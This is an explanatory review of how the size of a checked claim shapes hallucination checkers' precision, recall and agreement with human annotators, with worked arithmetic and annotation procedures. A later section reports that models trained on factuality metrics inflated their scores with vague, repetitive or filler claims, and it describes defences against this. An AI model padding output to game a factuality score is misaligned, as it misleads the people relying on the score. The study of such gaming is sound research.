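# Hallucination detection in language models: how the size of the checked claim affects precision, recall and agreement with human annotators

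## What a hallucination checker does and which units it can check

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word, and it can produce a false sentence as fluently as a true one. "Hallucination" usually means a statement in such text that the available evidence does not support. A hallucination checker is a second program, often another language model, that compares the text with a reference and flags the parts the reference does not support. Developers use checkers to hold back bad answers, compare models, and locate the faulty part of a long answer so that someone can correct it.

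A hallucination checker can give one verdict on a whole response, one on each sentence, or one on each small fact inside a sentence. The text that receives one verdict is a claim, whatever its size, and that size is the granularity of the check. Granularity affects how many errors the checker catches, how many false alarms it raises, and how well its verdicts match those of human annotators.

### Supported by what?

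Much of the later work builds on a definition from research on summaries. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, counted a summary as hallucinated if it contained a span (a stretch of words) that the input document did not support, even if the span was true. In one of their examples, a model's summary of a news article about the race for mayor of London correctly puts the election in 2016, but this counts as a hallucination because the article never gives the year.

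A sentence can be tested for faithfulness to a given source and for truth about the world, and it can pass either test while failing the other. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a user supplies a document saying that the 2024 Summer Olympics took place on Mars, then asks where they took place according to the document. The answer "Paris" is true but unfaithful to the document, and "Mars" is the reverse. Bang and colleagues want to reserve the word hallucination for conflicts with the model's input or training data, and to treat factual error as a separate problem. Other researchers use the word for both.

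How often the two tests disagree depends on the model and the unit counted. Maynez and colleagues found that over 90% of the material models added from outside the document was wrong. A year later, Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, labelled individual names, dates and numbers in 800 summaries by BART, a newer model. Of those that BART had added, 441 were true and 421 were false or impossible to confirm. The two studies used different models and counted different units, so their results do not directly contradict each other.

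The same claims can also score differently depending on the reference they are checked against. *RagChecker* (Ru, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) evaluates systems that look up documents and answer from them. It measures faithfulness as the share of a response's claims that the retrieved passages support, and correctness as the share that a known good answer supports. A claim copied from a misleading passage therefore raises faithfulness but lowers correctness. References also have gaps. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) took 30 statements about obscure people that Wikipedia did not support, searched the rest of the web, and found support for three.

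### From response to verdict

Most checkers that work on units smaller than a whole response split the text, find evidence, judge each claim and combine the verdicts. *FacTool* (Chern, Chern and colleagues, 2023) describes a typical version for long answers to factual questions. First, ChatGPT splits the answer into claims of at most 15 words and replaces unclear pronouns with names. A model then turns each claim into two search queries, and the system sends these to Google and collects the returned snippets. Next, ChatGPT or the stronger GPT-4 reasons about the claim and the snippets and labels the claim "true" or "false". Finally, the system classes the whole answer as non-factual if any claim is non-factual, which is one of several possible rules for combining verdicts.

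Other systems vary the steps. Min and colleagues retrieve five passages from the Wikipedia page of the person described and ask a model whether the claim is true or false. In summarization, the user has already supplied the document, so the checker doesn't need to search for one. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) uses no reference. It samples another 20 answers to the same prompt and tests each sentence of the original answer against them, on the theory that the samples will agree where the model has learned the facts and differ where it is hallucinating. Agreement among samples is only indirect evidence of truth, since a model can repeat a mistake.

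A checker can find only the errors contained in the claims it extracts in its first step. For mathematics problems, Chern and colleagues define a claim as one arithmetic operation. In one problem, every second glass in a shop costs 60% of the full price, but ChatGPT's solution multiplied the number of glasses by the full price. The multiplication was correct even though the reasoning was wrong, so none of the extracted claims contained the error.

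### One biography in five units

An invented example shows what the units look like:

> The German botanist Ilse Tarnow grew up in Rostock and studied in Berlin. She founded the Warnow Herbarium in 1958 and directed it until 1979.

Suppose the reference is an encyclopedia entry that confirms all of this except the founding year, which it gives as 1953.

| Unit | The biography in that form | Share flagged |
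| --- | --- | --- |
| Response | Both sentences together | 1 of 1 |
| Sentence | "The German botanist…"; **"She founded…"** | 1 of 2 |
| Atomic fact | Tarnow was German; Tarnow was a botanist; Tarnow grew up in Rostock; Tarnow studied in Berlin; Tarnow founded the Warnow Herbarium; **Tarnow founded the Warnow Herbarium in 1958**; Tarnow directed the Warnow Herbarium; Tarnow directed the Warnow Herbarium until 1979 | 1 of 8 |
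| Triplet | (Tarnow, nationality, German); (Tarnow, profession, botanist); (Tarnow, grew up in, Rostock); (Tarnow, studied in, Berlin); (Tarnow, founded, Warnow Herbarium); **(Warnow Herbarium, founding year, 1958)**; (Tarnow, directed Warnow Herbarium until, 1979) | 1 of 7 |
| Span | **1958** | 1 word of 25 |

An atomic fact is a short sentence meant to state a single piece of information. A triplet states that information as a subject, relation and object. A span keeps the original wording and only marks where the hallucination is.

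The text and its one error are the same in every row, but the prevalence of hallucination, the share of units that are wrong, ranges from 100% down to 4%. Another extractor might have listed seven atomic facts by merging the fifth and sixth, since the sixth implies the fifth. Triplets leave less room for such overlap, but their form limits what they can express. Hu, Ru and colleagues (2024), who proposed triplets for this purpose in *REFCHECKER*, concede that a triplet making Trump president of the US was correct in 2018 and incorrect in 2022. In the table, Tarnow's end date fits into a triplet only because the relation includes half the sentence.

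### How the units came into use

SelfCheckGPT, released in March 2023, was an early method for checking general model output sentence by sentence. Manakul and colleagues had GPT-3 write 238 Wikipedia-style passages and labelled all 1,908 sentences by hand. They acknowledged that one sentence can contain both true and false information, a difficulty reflected in the 631 sentences they placed in a middle category, "minor inaccurate".

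Two months later, Min and colleagues found that sentences in ChatGPT's biographies contained 4.4 atomic facts on average, and that 40% of the sentences mixed supported facts with unsupported ones. They argued that a "partly supported" label invites disagreement, while a strict label gives a nearly correct sentence the same zero as an entirely false one. They therefore checked each atomic fact and reported the share that was supported, which was 58% for ChatGPT (a model from 2022). In FacTool, published in July 2023, the unit depends on the task, so a claim can be an atomic fact, a block of code, a calculation, or a citation made up of title, year and authors.

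RefChecker introduced triplets in 2024. Hu and colleagues objected that atomic facts, which they call sub-sentences, have no clear structural definition, which makes it hard to write good examples for an extractor to imitate. The older units remained in use. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of FActScore, keeps its formula and assumptions, including that every atomic fact carries equal weight, so Tarnow's nationality counts as much as the founding of her herbarium. *FactSelfCheck* (2025) compares repeated samples by single facts instead of sentences, and notes that sentence and passage checks were still the most popular. By 2026 there were benchmarks for responses, spans and claims, and some covered several levels. *Mycelium*, a review of these benchmarks by Belikova and Rykov (2026), warns that headline scores from different levels are not directly comparable even when they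 have the same name.

### Three verdicts, often reduced to two

A claim is supported if the reference implies it, contradicted if the reference conflicts with it, and unverifiable if the reference does neither. Hu and colleagues call these relations entailment, contradiction and neutral, terms also used in earlier research on inference between sentences. The claim about Tarnow's founding year is contradicted because the entry gives 1953. If the entry didn't give the year, the same claim would be unverifiable.

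The older terms intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination overlap with the last two verdicts but do not reliably match them. In the survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), intrinsic output contradicts the source, and extrinsic output cannot be verified from it. Bang and colleagues call output intrinsic if it contradicts the input or merely lacks support in it, and they define extrinsic hallucination in relation to the training data.

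Many benchmarks merge "contradicted" and "unverifiable" into a single label such as "not supported", partly because a filter that lets through only supported claims treats both kinds alike. The border between them also depends on how complete one takes the reference to be. Min and colleagues examined 30 unsupported facts from PerplexityAI, a chatbot with a search engine. Thirteen conflicted with a particular sentence in Wikipedia. Seven were errors only because a detail was missing from a page that ought to have had it. In one of these, the chatbot listed the 1934 film *Cleopatra* among the notable films of the actress Julia Faye, but neither the page on Faye nor the page on the film mentions the other. Strictly by the definitions, that claim is unverifiable. Min and colleagues class it as a contradiction, and a reader who trusts Wikipedia's film pages would probably agree.

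Giving contradicted and unverifiable claims the same label makes the text harder to repair, because a contradicted date needs a correction and an unverifiable one needs more evidence. Belikova and Rykov make a similar complaint about labels that only separate hallucinated from not hallucinated. Even a set of three labels doesn't always correspond to supported, contradicted and unverifiable. SelfCheckGPT's "accurate", "minor inaccurate" and "major inaccurate" grade how inaccurate a sentence is, without distinguishing sentences the evidence contradicts from sentences it doesn't address.

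### Scoring the checker

To score a checker, researchers compare its verdicts with labels from people. Chern and colleagues did this for 233 claims from ChatGPT's answers to factual questions, of which 177 were true and 56 false. From the percentages they report for FacTool running on GPT-4, one can work back to the counts:

| | Checker flagged it | Checker accepted it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| False claims (56) | 45 | 11 |
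| True claims (177) | 26 | 151 |

Detector precision (P) is the share of flagged claims that are false, here 45 / (45 + 26), or 63.4%. Detector recall (R) is the share of false claims that the checker flagged, here 45 / 56, or 80.4%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2PR / (P + R), so it is low if either one is low. Here it is 70.9%.

Chern and colleagues report different figures for the same verdicts on the same claims, with a precision of 93.2%, a recall of 85.3% and an F1 of 89.1%. They treat "true" as the positive class, the class that the checker is supposed to find, so their precision is the share of accepted claims that are true (151 / 162) and their recall is the share of true claims that are accepted (151 / 177). Both conventions are legitimate, but a reader who takes 93% as the share of flagged claims that are false will be badly wrong, because more than a third of the claims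 the checker flagged as false were true.

Two other measures weight each class equally. Macro-F1 computes F1 separately for each verdict and averages the results, which here gives (89.1 + 70.9) / 2 = 80.0%. With three verdicts it averages three F1 values, as Hu and colleagues do. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on true claims and the accuracy on false claims, which here gives (85.3 + 80.4) / 2 = 82.8%. Plain accuracy on these claims is 84.1%, but a checker that accepted every claim would get 76%.

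The choice of positive class can even reverse a ranking. On this task Chern and colleagues found that ChatGPT, asked to check claims with no outside evidence, beat FacTool running on ChatGPT. The same reconstruction of counts gives:

| Checker | F1, true claims as positive | F1, false claims as positive | Macro-F1 | Balanced accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FacTool with GPT-4 | 89.1 | 70.9 | 80.0 | 82.8 |
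| FacTool with ChatGPT | 81.3 | 58.9 | 70.1 | 75.1 |
| ChatGPT without evidence | 84.9 | 36.0 | 60.4 | 59.5 |
| Accepts every claim | 86.3 | 0 | 43.2 | 50.0 |

ChatGPT without evidence scores higher than FacTool with ChatGPT in the first column because it accepts nearly every claim. It caught only 16 of the 56 false claims, while FacTool with ChatGPT caught 43. A checker that never flags anything would score higher than both by the paper's measure. When the goal is to find errors, it is more informative to treat false claims as the positive class.

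Papers differ on which class they count as positive. Min and colleagues use "not supported" when they test their checkers on single facts. Manakul and colleagues report results for detecting both non-factual and factual sentences, using the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarizes precision over all possible thresholds for flagging a sentence. Their best method scored 93.4 on non-factual sentences and 67.1 on factual ones. Much of the gap comes from prevalence, since 73% of the sentences were non-factual and random guessing would have scored 73.0 and 27.0. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) states the general rule that a detector giving every item the same score gets an area equal to the prevalence of errors. The baseline for F1 also changes with prevalence. In the FActScore data, flagging every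 fact gives an F1 of 71.4 on biographies by InstructGPT, an error-prone older model, and 30.9 on those by PerplexityAI.

### Three quantities called precision

Papers in this field also use "precision" for a score that grades the text rather than the checker. FActScore measures factual precision, the share of a response's claims that the reference supports. Tarnow's biography has a factual precision of 7 / 8, or 87.5%, regardless of how good the checker is. Factual precision ignores omissions, so a model can raise its score by writing less. The long-answer test in HalluLens therefore combines factual precision with a recall term that counts supported claims against a fixed quota, 32 in the experiments of Agnimo and colleagues. The combined score, called F1@K, also grades the response. Agnimo and colleagues count a response with an F1@K below 0.5 as an error and test whether a detector can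 identify it, so one experiment contains an F1 for the text and a precision for the detector.

An extractor's precision is the share of extracted claims that faithfully represent the response, whether or not the claims are true. Its recall falls when it leaves out things the response states. Hu and colleagues had people examine GPT-4's extractions from 30 responses and measured a precision of 98.2% and a recall of 92.2%. Ru and colleagues define a separate precision for the search component, which is the share of retrieved passages that contain something relevant.

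Suppose an extractor splits Tarnow's biography into the eight atomic facts but adds a ninth, about a museum, that isn't in the text. The extractor's precision is 8/9. A checker then examines the eight facts that are in the biography. It correctly flags the founding year and wrongly flags her studies in Berlin. Its detector precision is 50%, and its recall is 100% because the founding year is the only error. The biography's factual precision is still 87.5%, since seven of its eight facts are correct.

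A checker can also give the correct grade while misjudging individual claims. If it had flagged only Berlin and accepted 1958, it would have reported the correct 87.5% with a detector precision and recall of zero. Min and colleagues saw a milder form of this on ChatGPT's biographies. A checker built on ChatGPT reached an F1 of 80.2 on single facts but overestimated factual precision by 6.8 points, because it mostly erred by accepting unsupported facts. A checker built on a much smaller LLaMA model had an F1 of only 70.5 but came within 0.4 points of the human score, because the facts it wrongly accepted and those it wrongly flagged largely cancelled out.

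## How splitting and combining change precision and recall

A checker that splits a response into claims gives a verdict on each claim, but a developer deciding whether to show the response to a user needs a single verdict. A common way to combine the verdicts is the strict rule: the checker flags the response if it flags any claim. FacTool uses this rule, and so does the splitting test in *MiniCheck* (2024), which accepts a statement only if the document supports all of its atomic facts, usually two to four. The strict rule fits the ordinary idea of an error-free answer, but each additional true claim is another one the checker could wrongly flag.

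### The arithmetic of the strict rule

Let n be the number of claims, a the probability that the checker wrongly flags a true claim, and b the probability that it flags a false one. Assume for now that its errors on different claims are independent. It passes one true claim with probability 1 − a and all n with probability (1 − a)^n, so it flags a clean response with probability

1 − (1 − a)^n.

Now suppose one of the n claims is false. The response gets through only if the checker misses the false claim and also passes the n − 1 true ones, so the probability of a flag is

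1 − (1 − b)(1 − a)^(n−1).

For example, a checker might wrongly flag 5% of correct claims (a) and catch 80% of false ones (b). If one flagged claim is enough to flag a response, it flags 40% of clean ten-claim responses and 87% of those with one error. In a set of 100 such responses, half of which contain one error, it flags about 44 of the ones with an error and 20 of the clean ones, so its precision is 69%.

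A checker that reads the whole response at once might catch 60% of the bad responses and wrongly flag 10% of the clean ones, which gives it a precision of 86%. The splitting checker has a higher F1 (77% to 71%) but a slightly lower balanced accuracy (74% to 75%). The choice between them depends on whether a missed error is worse than a false alarm.

Some of the splitting checker's recall is due to luck. It catches the false claim in 80% of responses that contain one. In another 7%, it misses the false claim but flags a true one. Response-level scoring counts these cases as successes.

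With a and b held fixed, longer responses push recall up and precision down:

| Claims per response | Clean responses flagged | Responses with one error flagged | Precision if half contain an error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5% | 80% | 94% |
| 5 | 23% | 84% | 79% |
| 10 | 40% | 87% | 69% |
| 20 | 64% | 92% | 59% |
| 40 | 87% | 97% | 53% |

Statisticians call this multiple testing. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, gives the same 64% as the chance of at least one false positive among 20 independent tests at the 5% level. One standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. A checker could similarly require stronger evidence before flagging a claim in a long response, but it would then miss more false claims.

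The splitting checker would match the whole-response checker's 10% false alarm rate on ten claims if *a* were about 1%. If *b* stayed at 80%, its recall would then be 82% and its precision 89%, both higher than the whole-response checker's.

Real checkers can wrongly reject far more than 1% of supported claims. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) audited VeriScore, a system that checks claims against web search results. Two of them labelled 300 claims, half of which VeriScore had accepted and half rejected. Among the claims on which the two annotators agreed, VeriScore was right on 97% of those it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. If these claims were also split about evenly between accepted and rejected, VeriScore had wrongly rejected roughly one supported claim in four. With *a* that high, the strict rule would flag about 95%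 of clean ten-claim responses, and the untrained model's biographies in the study were longer, averaging 28 claims. One cause of the wrong rejections is that VeriScore gives a true claim with no retrieved evidence the same label as a false one.

### When the checker's errors are correlated

Claims from one response share a topic, a reference and often a sentence, so a checker that misreads the reference will probably misjudge several of them. Similarly, *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach* (2026) notes that if statistical tests are positively correlated, 1 − (1 − a)^n is an upper bound on the chance of at least one false positive in n tests, where a is the false positive rate of each test.

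The difference can be large. Suppose the checker misreads the reference for one response in ten, flags each true claim in those responses with probability 50%, and raises no false alarms elsewhere. It still wrongly flags 5% of true claims on average, but only 10% of clean ten-claim responses, because the false alarms are concentrated in a few responses. Precision rises from 69% to 89%. Recall on responses with one error drops from 87% to 82%, because fewer false alarms fall on responses whose real error the checker missed.

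In this example, the errors on any two true claims have a correlation of 0.47. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, found a correlation of 0.53 between an automatic verifier's errors on answers to the same mathematics problem, using 24,998 sets of eight answers written by a small model. At that correlation, eight checks are equivalent to 8 / (1 + 7 × 0.53), or about 1.7, independent ones. The figure does not carry over directly to claims within a response, because it comes from separate answers, and Xin warns that it may partly reflect how hard each problem was.

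When a response contains several errors, a checker is more likely to miss all of them if its misses are correlated. With two false claims, a checker that catches 80% of false claims (b = 80%) misses both 4% of the time if its misses are independent, and 20% of the time if they always occur together.

### Smaller units make errors rarer

Precision also depends on prevalence. If a share p of the units is false, then

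precision = pb / (pb + (1 − p)a).

Take the same collection of responses, half of them clean and half with one false claim in ten. Suppose each response has five sentences and 100 words, one of which is wrong in the bad responses. Now give a checker the same a = 5% and b = 80% at every size of unit:

| Unit judged | Prevalence | Precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Response | 50% | 94% | 80% |
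| Sentence | 10% | 64% | 80% |
| Claim | 5% | 46% | 80% |
| Word | 0.5% | 7% | 80% |

Precision falls from 94% to 7% even though the checker distinguishes true units from false ones equally well throughout. It falls because true units increasingly outnumber false ones, and the checker can wrongly flag any true unit as false.

The third row describes the same checker as the strict-rule example. The same set of verdicts therefore has a precision of 46% if researchers score each claim separately and 69% if they first combine the verdicts for each response. A reader who saw 46% in one paper and 69% in another could easily conclude that the second paper's checker was better.

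Real data show the shift in prevalence, though it is less steep where errors are common. Kamoi, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *WiCE*, split sentences from Wikipedia into an average of three smaller claims and had people compare each claim with the web pages that the sentence cited. In their development set, the pages fully supported 56% of the small claims but only 33% of the whole sentences. If support for the three parts of a sentence were independent, only about 17% of sentences (0.56 cubed) would have been fully supported, so errors in this text also tend to occur together in the same sentences. Kamoi and colleagues discarded sentences when a weaker model judged every part to be supported, which also affects these shares.

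In practice, a and b change as the unit shrinks. A short claim is easier to judge, but splitting introduces errors. Hu, Long and Wang (2024) measured this trade-off in *Decomposition Dilemmas*. Prevalence also affects chance-corrected agreement between human annotators.

### Other ways to combine verdicts

A more lenient rule flags a response only if the share of flagged claims passes some threshold. With ten claims and the same independent error rates as before, the results are:

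| Rule | Clean responses flagged | Flagged with one false claim | Flagged with three false claims |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any claim flagged (strict rule) | 40% | 87% | 99% |
| At least two claims flagged | 9% | 31% | 93% |
| More than half of the claims flagged | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 1% |
| Strict rule after three independent checks of each claim, majority verdict | 7% | 90% | over 99% |

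Requiring two flags means ignoring a single flag, whether it is a false alarm or a real error. This works for finding generally unreliable answers, but not for finding a single wrong dosage. Requiring flags on more than half of the claims works only for text that is mostly false.

Voting on each claim before applying the strict rule looks best, but the figures assume that the three checks err independently. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested that assumption by having nine language models judge the same 1,000 items. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The panel carried about as much information as 2.2 independent votes. About half of the mistakes on those 51 items were incorrect verdicts of "contradiction", false alarms that a majority vote would not remove.

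Many checkers give each claim a support score between 0 and 1, and the rule combines these scores. Taking the minimum is the strict rule again, since one low score is enough to fail the response. An arithmetic mean lets high scores offset a low one. The harmonic mean (the number of claims divided by the sum of 1/score) lies between the two. Suppose nine claims score 0.95 and the tenth scores 0.05. The arithmetic mean is 0.86, the harmonic mean is 0.34 and the minimum is 0.05, so with a threshold of 0.5 the response passes only under the arithmetic mean. If the tenth claim scores 0.3 instead, the harmonic mean rises to 0.78 and the response passes under that rule too, but it still fails under the minimum.

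Hu, Long and Wang use the harmonic mean of the claim scores, with a threshold of 0.5, because the minimum is sensitive to the checker's mistakes. Doubtful claims lower the harmonic mean slightly and near-zero claims lower it sharply, but a single claim has less effect in a longer response. If all other claims score 0.95, a single bad claim must score below 0.17 to bring a response of five claims under the threshold, and below 0.05 for a response of twenty.

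*Hallucination Detection with Small Language Models* (2025) compared the minimum, the maximum and three kinds of mean as ways to combine sentence scores. The harmonic mean gave the best results. The maximum, which uses only the highest sentence score, did badly on responses that mixed correct and hallucinated sentences.

The same choice arises for detectors that use a model's word-by-word signals, and the published results conflict. In *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026), using the strongest signal beat averaging in all twelve combinations of model and dataset. In *HALT* (2026), averaging only the top 15% of signals beat averaging all of them by 1.8 points of macro-F1 and using the strongest signal by 2.4. Averaging all the signals dilutes a short error, but the strongest signal may be noise.

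A rule for combining verdicts must also cover unverifiable claims. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *JointCQ*, flag a sentence if any of its claims is hallucinated and a response if any of its sentences is, but they count unverifiable claims as not hallucinated. Hu and colleagues, comparing RefChecker's triplets with other units, gave each response the worst verdict among its units, with contradicted as the worst, then unverifiable, then supported. A response with nine supported claims and one unverifiable claim is therefore not hallucinated under the first rule and unverifiable under the second.

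Some systems have no fixed rule for combining verdicts. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) describes one that passes the verdicts and the evidence to another language model, which judges the whole claim. Such a model could in principle take into account how the parts relate, which simple counting cannot do. *Generating Literal and Implied Subquestions to Fact-check Complex Claims* (2022) gives an example of counting going wrong in an earlier system, which split a claim into yes-or-no questions and used the share of "yes" answers as its degree of truth. If the claim was that someone implied something and the question was whether the person did *not* imply it, a "yes" counted for the claim instead of against it.

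### The denominator is a choice

Factual precision avoids the all-or-nothing verdict, but it depends on how many claims the extractor produces. If eight of a response's ten claims are true, its factual precision is 80%. Adding five trivial true statements to the response raises the score to 13/15, or 87%. If the extractor instead splits one of the original response's two false claims into three false claims, the score falls to 8/12, or 67%, even though the text is the same.

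Belikova and Rykov conclude that claim-level results from different splitting policies are not interchangeable. *DecMetrics* (Huang, 2025) proposes measuring the redundancy of a list of claims by grouping those that imply one another and computing the entropy of the groups. The entropy is highest when every claim is in its own group. The eight atomic facts in Tarnow's biography form six groups, because founding the herbarium in 1958 implies founding it, and directing it until 1979 implies directing it. Their entropy is 1.73, compared with 2.08 for eight unrelated facts.

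*TriQua* (2026) counts each repeated fact only once. On 157 biographies written by ChatGPT, this brought the number of facts in the denominator closer to the number in the human annotations.

Measured precision also depends on how researchers average over responses. In the experiments of Amatya and colleagues, the untrained model's biographies contained on average 27.6 claims, of which 12.0 were supported. Pooling all the claims would give a factual precision of 43%. They report 35% because they average the precision of each response, which gives short and long responses equal weight. They also count responses with no claims as zero. For one model, trained to give very short answers, leaving out those responses would have raised factual precision on a set of general instructions from 10% to 78%.

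### Filtering out trivial and repeated claims

A model can inflate its factual precision by adding statements that are safely true. To test how far this goes, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, trained two models to write biographies that either made vague statements true of nearly anyone or repeated easy facts in different words. By FActScore, ordinary biographies from Mistral, a 7-billion-parameter model, had a factual precision of 54%. After training, its vague biographies scored 83% and its repetitive ones 78%. Even GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019, reached 82% with vague biographies.

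The remedy that Jiang and colleagues propose, Core, sits between the extractor and the checker and selects which claims to count:

1. It gives each claim a weight of −log P, where P is the estimated probability of the claim given only statements that hold for any subject, such as "this is a person". A claim with a probability of 99% gets a weight of 0.01, and one with a probability of 5% gets 3.0.
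2. It discards claims that the generic statements already imply.
3. From the rest it picks the set with the greatest total weight in which no claim implies another. Most of the chosen claims must also follow from the sentence they came from, which guards against an extractor's inventions.

The checker then judges only the selected claims. The weights also stop a model from getting partial credit by listing alternatives. If a model writes that a coin landed heads and tails, splitting the sentence gives two claims, one of them true, and a score of 50%. Core can instead keep the combined claim, which is false, and score it 0%.

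| Biographies, scored by FActScore | Without Core | With Core |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral, ordinary | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral, vague | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral, repetitive | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, vague | 82.2% | 0.7% |
| GPT-2, repetitive | 35.4% | 5.4% |

In a second test, Jiang and colleagues inserted errors into ordinary biographies and then padded them with vague or repetitive sentences. With enough padding, the corrupted biographies scored higher than the clean originals on plain FActScore, but never on FActScore with Core.

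These experiments show that Core resists the kinds of padding it was designed to counter, but not that it scores ordinary text more accurately, because Jiang and colleagues did not compare its scores with human judgments. Core also lowers the scores of ordinary text, by less than half a point for biographies scored with SAFE (a checker that uses web search) and by 12 points for medical answers scored the same way. Some of the claims it removes from a medical answer may be ones a patient needs to hear, even if they are predictable.

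Padding also occurs in text not designed to cheat. Amatya and colleagues found "filler" claims, which are supported but do not address the prompt, in about two fifths of the biographies from each method that wrote at length. Removing irrelevant claims lowered factual precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on general instructions. Those drops are upper limits because the model that judged relevance was right about only 55% of the claims it removed.

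One of the training methods they examined rewarded the model with S / (1 + T), where S is the number of supported claims and T the total. The 1 avoids division by zero, but it also gives longer answers a higher reward when the share of supported claims is the same. An answer with 8 supported claims out of 10 gets 0.73, and one with 16 out of 20 gets 0.76. The reward rose with the number of filler claims. Core would not necessarily remove these claims, because an irrelevant fact can be both surprising and new. Jiang and colleagues allow the weights to include a separate relevance test.

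### Why factual recall needs a list

Factual recall is the share of the facts a good answer would contain that the response includes, so it would capture the omissions that factual precision ignores. To calculate it, someone has to list those facts, because the response alone doesn't show what is missing. When Hu and colleagues judge triplets, they leave out anything in the reference that the response fails to mention, although they grant that such omissions may matter for some tasks.

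*All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025) explains that SAFE replaces the list with a chosen quota of K supported facts. HalluLens does the same. A response with S supported claims has a recall of S/K, capped at 1. Tarnow's biography has seven supported facts and a factual precision of 87.5%. With K = 7, its recall is 100% and its F1 is 93%. With K = 20, its recall is 35% and its F1 is 50%. These scores don't depend on what her encyclopedia entry says, and seven trivial supported facts would give the same recall.

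Researchers often set K to the median number of claims in the responses they are comparing, so a model's score can change when they add another model to the comparison. Amatya and colleagues found that the F1 of identical responses changed by more than 10 points in this way.

A real list removes that dependence but requires someone to judge which facts are important. If Tarnow's entry contained 60 facts, a two-sentence biography would have very low recall against the full list, even if it included everything a reader wanted. An editor could cut the list to the ten most important facts, but another editor would probably choose a somewhat different ten.

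## How people label claims and how agreement is measured

Human labels are the standard for scoring a checker, but two annotators given the same claim and evidence sometimes disagree. An agreement figure measures how often they choose the same label. Its interpretation depends on who wrote the claims, what the annotators saw and how rare hallucinations were.

### The annotation job, step by step

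Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, describe the job in detail for their Japanese benchmark, JSFactCheckBench. They collected 170 answers from eleven language models to questions about misleading information on Japanese social media. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model split the answers into claims and replaced pronouns with names. For each claim, a web search supplied up to ten pages, all from a fixed list of domains such as government sites and newspapers. Three professional annotators then worked separately. For every claim, each of them:

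1. read the question and the whole answer;
2. opened the pages in order and stopped once the evidence settled the claim;
3. chose "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information", or one of two extra labels for claims that nobody could verify in principle (such as opinions) and for garbled ones;
4. recorded the page and passage behind a verdict of "supported" or "refuted", and in a refuted claim marked the smallest stretch of words that needed correcting;
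5. noted whether the claim answered the question directly, added background or was irrelevant.

One annotation took about three minutes and cost $2.50, so a claim labelled by three people cost $7.50.

When the three annotators disagreed, a verdict backed by evidence took priority over "not enough information", so one annotator who found a supporting passage overrode two who didn't. If some chose "supported" and others "refuted", the majority decided. These rules resolved 98% of the verdicts, and two more annotators discussed the rest.

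The rule works well when evidence is easy to miss, but badly when annotators read too much into a page. With three annotators working independently, if a deciding passage exists and each has a 70% chance of finding it, at least one finds it for 97% of such claims, while a majority finds it for only 78%. If nothing settles the claim and each annotator has a 5% chance of seeing support anyway, the rule mislabels 14% of such claims, while a majority vote would mislabel under 1%.

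For RefChecker, Hu and colleagues had Claude 2 extract triplets and trained six language-processing experts to label them. The experts could also mark a triplet as "bad" if it misstated the response, and the researchers removed those triplets. When the reference was a set of retrieved passages, a triplet counted as supported if any one passage supported it.

In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, Akhter and colleagues started from 399 Twitter rumours about five news events. They used GPT-3.5 to split the rumours and checked that each part made sense by itself. Three PhD students then highlighted evidence in news articles from within two days of the event. A claim was labelled true if there was only supporting evidence, false if there was only opposing evidence, and "unverified" if there was both or neither.

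Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*, labelled errors instead of claims. They took 1,650 summaries that earlier annotators had examined and rewrote those annotators' explanations so that each described one error. They then had GPT-4o suggest as many further errors as it could, and accepted or rejected each suggestion. The number of known errors rose by 31%, from 1,627 to 2,131. Of 500 summaries that the earlier annotators had passed as consistent, 128 contained errors.

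| Study | Source of the items | Judges | Items judged more than once | Reported agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hu and colleagues | Claude 2 (11,000 triplets) | Six trained experts | 23% | 95% raw |
| Akhter and colleagues | GPT-3.5, checked by hand (1,169 claims) | Three PhD students | 300 claims | Bennett's S 0.81 |
| Niwa and colleagues | Llama 3 (1,913 claims) | Three professionals | All; two others relabelled 50 | 94% raw on the 50 |
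| Peisakhovsky and colleagues | Earlier annotators and GPT-4o (2,131 errors) | The researchers | Suggestions for 150 summaries | 88% raw, kappa 0.73 |
| Min and colleagues, 2023 | InstructGPT, revised by people | Freelance fact-checkers | 10% | 88% to 96% raw |

Only JSFactCheckBench has several independent labels for every claim. In the other datasets, one person labelled most of the items, so that person's mistakes remain in the final data.

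To measure agreement on JSFactCheckBench, two people other than its three original annotators relabelled 50 claims after receiving the passage behind each original verdict. Both of their labels matched the original on 47 claims (94%). This tests whether people read a passage the same way, but not whether they would have found it. It also provides little evidence about agreement on "not enough information", the label for 29% of the claims, because the annotators recorded no passage for those. With only 50 claims, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 84% to 98%.

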